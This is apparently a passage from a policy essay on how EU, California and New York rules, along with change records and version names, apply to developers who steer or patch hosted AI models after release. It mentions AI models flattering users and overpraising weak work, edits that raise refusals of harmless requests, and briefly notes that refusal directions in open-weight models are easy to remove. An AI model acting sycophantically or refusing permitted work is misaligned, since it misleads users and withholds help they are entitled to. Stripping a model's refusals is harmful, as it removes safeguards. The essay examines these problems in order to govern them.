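The critics seem to have objected mainly to concealment. One of the three methods, prompt modification, isn't an internal edit, and Lambert objected equally to changing the model and changing "the data presented to it" without notice. When Anthropic moved to a visible classifier, he credited it with quickly fixing one of his key concerns but said this didn't fully restore trust. Howard's complaint about power doesn't depend on concealment or editing, and the visible fallback doesn't address it.

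Anthropic had already released a model with edited activations without this kind of trouble. In May 2024 it offered Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified feature for the bridge. Users chose to talk to it, and the effect was obvious. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. The edit surely made the model worse at many tasks, but nobody had reason to mistake its answers for the model's best work. This supports the view that people don't object to activation edits as such. It is weaker evidence about how they react to restrictions, because the demonstration lasted only a day and took nothing away from anyone.

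Even if Anthropic had kept a steering vector in Fable 5 and displayed a notice whenever it was on, users would not have known how it affected the model's honesty, refusals or other work. Opus 4.8, by contrast, is a released model with its own system card, and anyone can select it and test it. To make an announced edit as easy to trust, Anthropic would have had to publish tests of the edited model or let outsiders switch the edit on and run their own.

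## Records and legal responsibility

Anthropic described its hidden limits in a system card, so the public could at least debate them. Laws written mainly for newly trained models determine whether a developer must disclose an internal edit, and to whom.

Suppose a developer learns that its hosted model praises weak work. Overnight, the developer builds a steering vector to reduce flattery and applies it to every request. By morning, millions of people are using a model that behaves differently under the same name. The developer trained the model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns over $500 million a year, and has customers in the European Union, California and New York.

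Building the vector takes very little computing power. If the developer runs 1,000 texts of 500 tokens through the model, at 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, the total is

1,000 × 500 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 10¹⁷ operations

or one two-billionth of what training took. A law that regulated changes by their training compute would miss this one. But the laws below mostly use compute to decide which models they cover, and apply other criteria when a developer changes its own model.

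### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcing the Act's duties for these models, so those duties are now enforceable.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider (roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name) must keep technical documentation up to date, including the model's tests and their results. The provider must give this documentation to regulators on request, and must give information about the model to companies that build it into their products. If a model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use.

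The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The overnight steering vector therefore does not create a new model, and the provider's existing duties cover it however little compute it used. The guidelines give compression and merging of weights as examples and don't mention steering, but the Commission defines "model" so broadly that activation edits are almost certainly covered too. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

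The documentation duty does not require developers to tell ordinary users about the vector. Developers of free, open-source models are entirely exempt from the duty unless the model poses systemic risk, so a small open-weight developer could publish a patched file without documenting the patch.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, is more specific. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories promise to keep model documentation current and to inform companies that build on the model. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit.

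Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a company must update that report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example because the model's capabilities or propensities have changed. If the cause is a deliberate change, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The company must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days. A company acting in good faith can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report, but this extends only the delivery deadline.

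Whether the flattery vector requires all this depends on its side effects. The Code's specified systemic risks are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, and a vector that only makes praise more honest wouldn't undermine an argument about any of them. But Goyal and Daumé found that vectors built for other purposes can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. If the flattery vector did that to a model whose risk assessment relied on refusals, the developer would have to reassess the model before releasing the vector.

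The developer can't know which case applies until it has run the safety tests. This gives it an incentive to skip them, because without the results it has fewer grounds to believe anything is wrong. The Code reduces this problem by requiring lighter evaluations at points the developer sets in advance, such as a stage of development or a date. A careful developer would make every edit to the model's weights or activations one of those points.

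The update rule has no exception for urgent repairs. A company can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so it may be able to release the edit overnight if the tests are ready. Otherwise it would have to use another fix while it finished the assessment, and that fix could also be a material change.

The AI Office may still learn about smaller edits later, because a company has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for unchanged models. The company also has to keep a detailed description of the model's architecture and safety measures for at least ten years after release. The vector probably belongs in that description, since it is part of how the model computes its answers.

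If the steered model contributed to someone's death, the company would have 10 days to report the incident after learning of the model's involvement. It would have 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which would be hard to write without a log of which edits were active during the conversation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. It does not cover models below that threshold, however capable or widely used they are.

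The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. National Law Review lists this among the duties already in effect. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides when a modification is substantial.

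The developer's own rule therefore largely determines whether the overnight vector requires a report. The vector is exempt if the rule counts only new training runs, but may not be if the rule counts measured changes in refusal or deception. Once the developer publishes its framework, however, it has to follow that framework. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

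Even if the vector did require a report, the developer might leave it out. The required contents are mostly general, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, though large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments. Nothing on the list requires a description of what changed. The ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so a false claim that nobody had altered the model's tone would probably fall under general consumer-protection law.

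The definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, where a weight is a number in the model that training adjusts. Read literally, this might not cover an employee secretly adding a steering vector, because the vector isn't a trained weight, even though it can have the same effect as secretly editing a weight matrix, which could be covered.

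OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for SB 53 and the EU Code, commits OpenAI to recording why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. OpenAI could list any change to weights or activations as one of those conditions. A vector added to reduce flattery might still be overlooked, because the framework's risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

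New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute threshold and phrase about substantial modification, and again leaves large developers to explain how they apply the phrase.

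The deadlines and penalties are stricter. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost a large developer up to $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it when its contents change materially. Adding the vector wouldn't require a renewal, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

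| Rule | In force in early December 2026? | How it could cover the vector |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation duty | Yes | The steered model is still the same model, so its documents must stay current |
| EU systemic-risk duty | Yes | The provider must assess risk throughout the model's life |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | The vector materially undermines the case for accepting the risks |
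| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer's own framework counts it as a substantial modification |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | As in California |

Bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress, but none has passed. A bill that required approval before a model's release would not cover the vector unless it treated later changes as releases. Anthropic has proposed a federal rule under which developers would publish system cards at deployment and update them if they substantially modify a model. That rule would cover changes made after release, but someone would still have to define "substantially". Both state laws let the state accept an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents, so a federal law could replace that part of them.

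### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulation offers a way to avoid arguing about each change after it is made. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without another application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new application.

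For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan would set the minimum share of strokes the program must still find and the maximum rate of false alarms. If a retrained version missed either limit, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

A model developer could write a similar plan for internal edits. The plan might allow caps on a few named traits, such as flattery, up to a set strength. The developer could release an edit only if resistance to jailbreaks fell by less than 2 points and refusals of harmless requests rose by less than 1 point. It would have to remove the edit within 60 days. The developer could then release an anticipated repair overnight, because most of the risk assessment would already be done. Setting the limits in advance would also make it harder to relax them when complaints are coming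 in.

Device plans work because a device has a defined intended use, and the planned changes must stay within it. The maker of a stroke detector can measure how well it does its one job. People use a general-purpose model for coding, companionship, medical questions and much else, so no developer can list everything an edit might affect. Many faults are also impossible to plan for. For example, a plan written before GPT-5.5's release would probably not have covered a fault involving goblins.

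Another obstacle is institutional, because a device plan is part of an approval the manufacturer already needs, and the AI rules have no equivalent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure rather than approval, and the EU Code requires a company to report to the AI Office but not to wait for its permission. The Code does require a small part of such a plan. A Model Report must describe, at a high level, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and which new or materially updated safety measures it plans. A company could add test limits for internal edits to that report without any change in the law.

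For general-purpose models, approval of a plan would work better if it covered a method and its tests rather than particular repairs. The plan should include small, reversible edits to a hosted model, but not edits to released weights.

### A usable change record

The laws leave developers a lot of freedom over how to record an individual edit. The table shows a possible record for the flattery vector, with invented figures.

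| Field | Example entry | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Praises weak essays as excellent | Everyone |
| Evidence | 212 of 400 weak test essays overpraised (53%); user complaints from June 3 | Everyone, without users' texts |
| Exact edit | Subtract 0.8 times vector F-12 from the residual stream at layer 31, for every token of every request | Regulators and auditors; the public sees "activation edit, all requests" |
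| Checkpoint | Fingerprint of the weights file, plus versions of the system prompt, filters and serving software | Regulators, auditors and business customers |
| Tests | Overpraise down to 56 of 400 (14%); also jailbreaks, harmless requests, mathematics and good essays | Everyone, with some attack prompts withheld |
| Known side effects | Refusals of harmless requests up from 1.0% to 1.4%; replies to grieving users rated less warm | Everyone |
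| Approver | A named manager who didn't build the edit | Regulators and auditors; the public sees the job title |
| Expiry date | August 15, unless the approver renews it with new tests | Everyone |
| Method of reversal | Set the strength to zero; took six minutes in a rehearsal; restore the previous prompt | Regulators and auditors |

The entry for the exact edit must let another engineer rebuild the model as it ran on a given day. It has to include the vector itself, because a description such as "reduced flattery" could fit thousands of vectors. For a weight edit, the developer should keep the change to the matrix or the old checkpoint. The entry for a gated edit must also include the gate's threshold and a log of the requests that opened the gate.

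Parts of a change record should stay private. A published vector could help someone with a copy of the weights reverse the edit, and a full list of test prompts would help attackers. California and New York both let developers redact documents published under their laws to protect trade secrets or security, but developers must describe the redaction where possible and keep the full text for five years. The same practice would suit a change record, because users would know that an edit exists and what it is meant to do, and an auditor could check the details.

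Laboratories already publish parts of such a record. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives the results of its self-harm tests with and without the system prompt, including margins of error, which is the kind of evidence the record should include. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users covers the fault, the tests that missed it and the rollback. But OpenAI published it after the update had failed, and admitted that its ordinary release notes had contained too little detail.

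The changelog Anthropic added after the dispute over Fable 5's hidden limits is less useful because it tracked changes to the system card, not to the model. The EU Code has a similar weakness. It requires a changelog of the Model Report, so a company could comply and still have no single list of the edits active in its model.

### Names that stay the same

OpenAI released all its major updates to GPT-4o under one name. European law similarly treats a model as the same model throughout its life. This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a model, but it doesn't help a customer whose product stops working after an update.

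A date in the model's name helps if the developer keeps everything behind that name fixed. Checking the weights file isn't enough to confirm this. The file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, changes if someone edits even one weight. But the flattery vector changes the model's answers without changing the file, so the fingerprint stays the same.

The version name should cover everything that shapes an answer: the weights, adapters, vectors, system prompt and filters. A developer could keep the familiar name for the public and attach a longer identifier to each response, such as "checkpoint 7, patch 12". Customers could store the identifier with their test results and look up patch 12 in the public record. If an edit applies only to some requests, the identifier should also show whether it was active. If showing this would help attackers, the developer could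 record it in a private log instead.

Some customers will want to stay on the old version. That is reasonable when a patch reduces flattery, because the patch might make a tutoring app too blunt, and a few weeks of overlap would give customers time to test it. But if a patch stops a model from giving weapons instructions, the developer should apply it for everyone at once and announce it, because attackers would choose the unpatched version.

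### When a customer undoes the patch

Suppose a customer fine-tunes the patched model on 10 million tokens of its own support conversations, and the model starts flattering people again.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The European Commission suggests a test of whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. At about six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes

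6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

while a third of the original training compute is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. The customer has used less than a ten-millionth of the threshold. If it didn't know how much compute the developer had used and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵, which is still far out of reach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

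A compute threshold can miss significant internal edits. The Commission reasons that a modification above the threshold will probably change the model significantly, but a much smaller one can do so too. For example, someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusal direction with almost no compute. The compute test is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that such an edit significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but a company planning its compliance is likely to rely on the threshold.

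For a hosted model, it can be unclear who made the modification, because the customer supplied the data but the developer ran the training and holds the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor, which suggests that the developer would count as the modifier. The customer may still have separate duties as the provider of a product built on the model.

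The American laws place even less responsibility on the customer. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers companies that trained a frontier model themselves, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it excludes companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. California's definition is nearly identical.

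None of these rules determines who pays for harm. The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability. The RAISE Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it leaves existing remedies in place. It also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible. In American courts, liability would probably depend largely on ordinary questions of negligence, such as whether the company knew that fine-tuning could remove the patch and whether it warned anyone.

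The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, which should include adding a steering vector to a model on its own servers. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability. It is unknown whether courts will count a small fine-tuning run as a substantial modification.

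It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the failure. On a hosted service, the developer knows about the patch, has the test for the fault and can run it on every fine-tuned copy. It should do so and, if the fault has returned, either reapply the patch or warn the customer. The customer should be responsible for the data it chose and for testing its own product, including after a warning.

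When a model's weights are open, the developer can't track copies of the model, so more of the responsibility has to fall on whoever modifies and supplies a copy. The developer should still publish the patch record and a test for the fault, because a customer can't reasonably be blamed for erasing a repair that nobody told it about.
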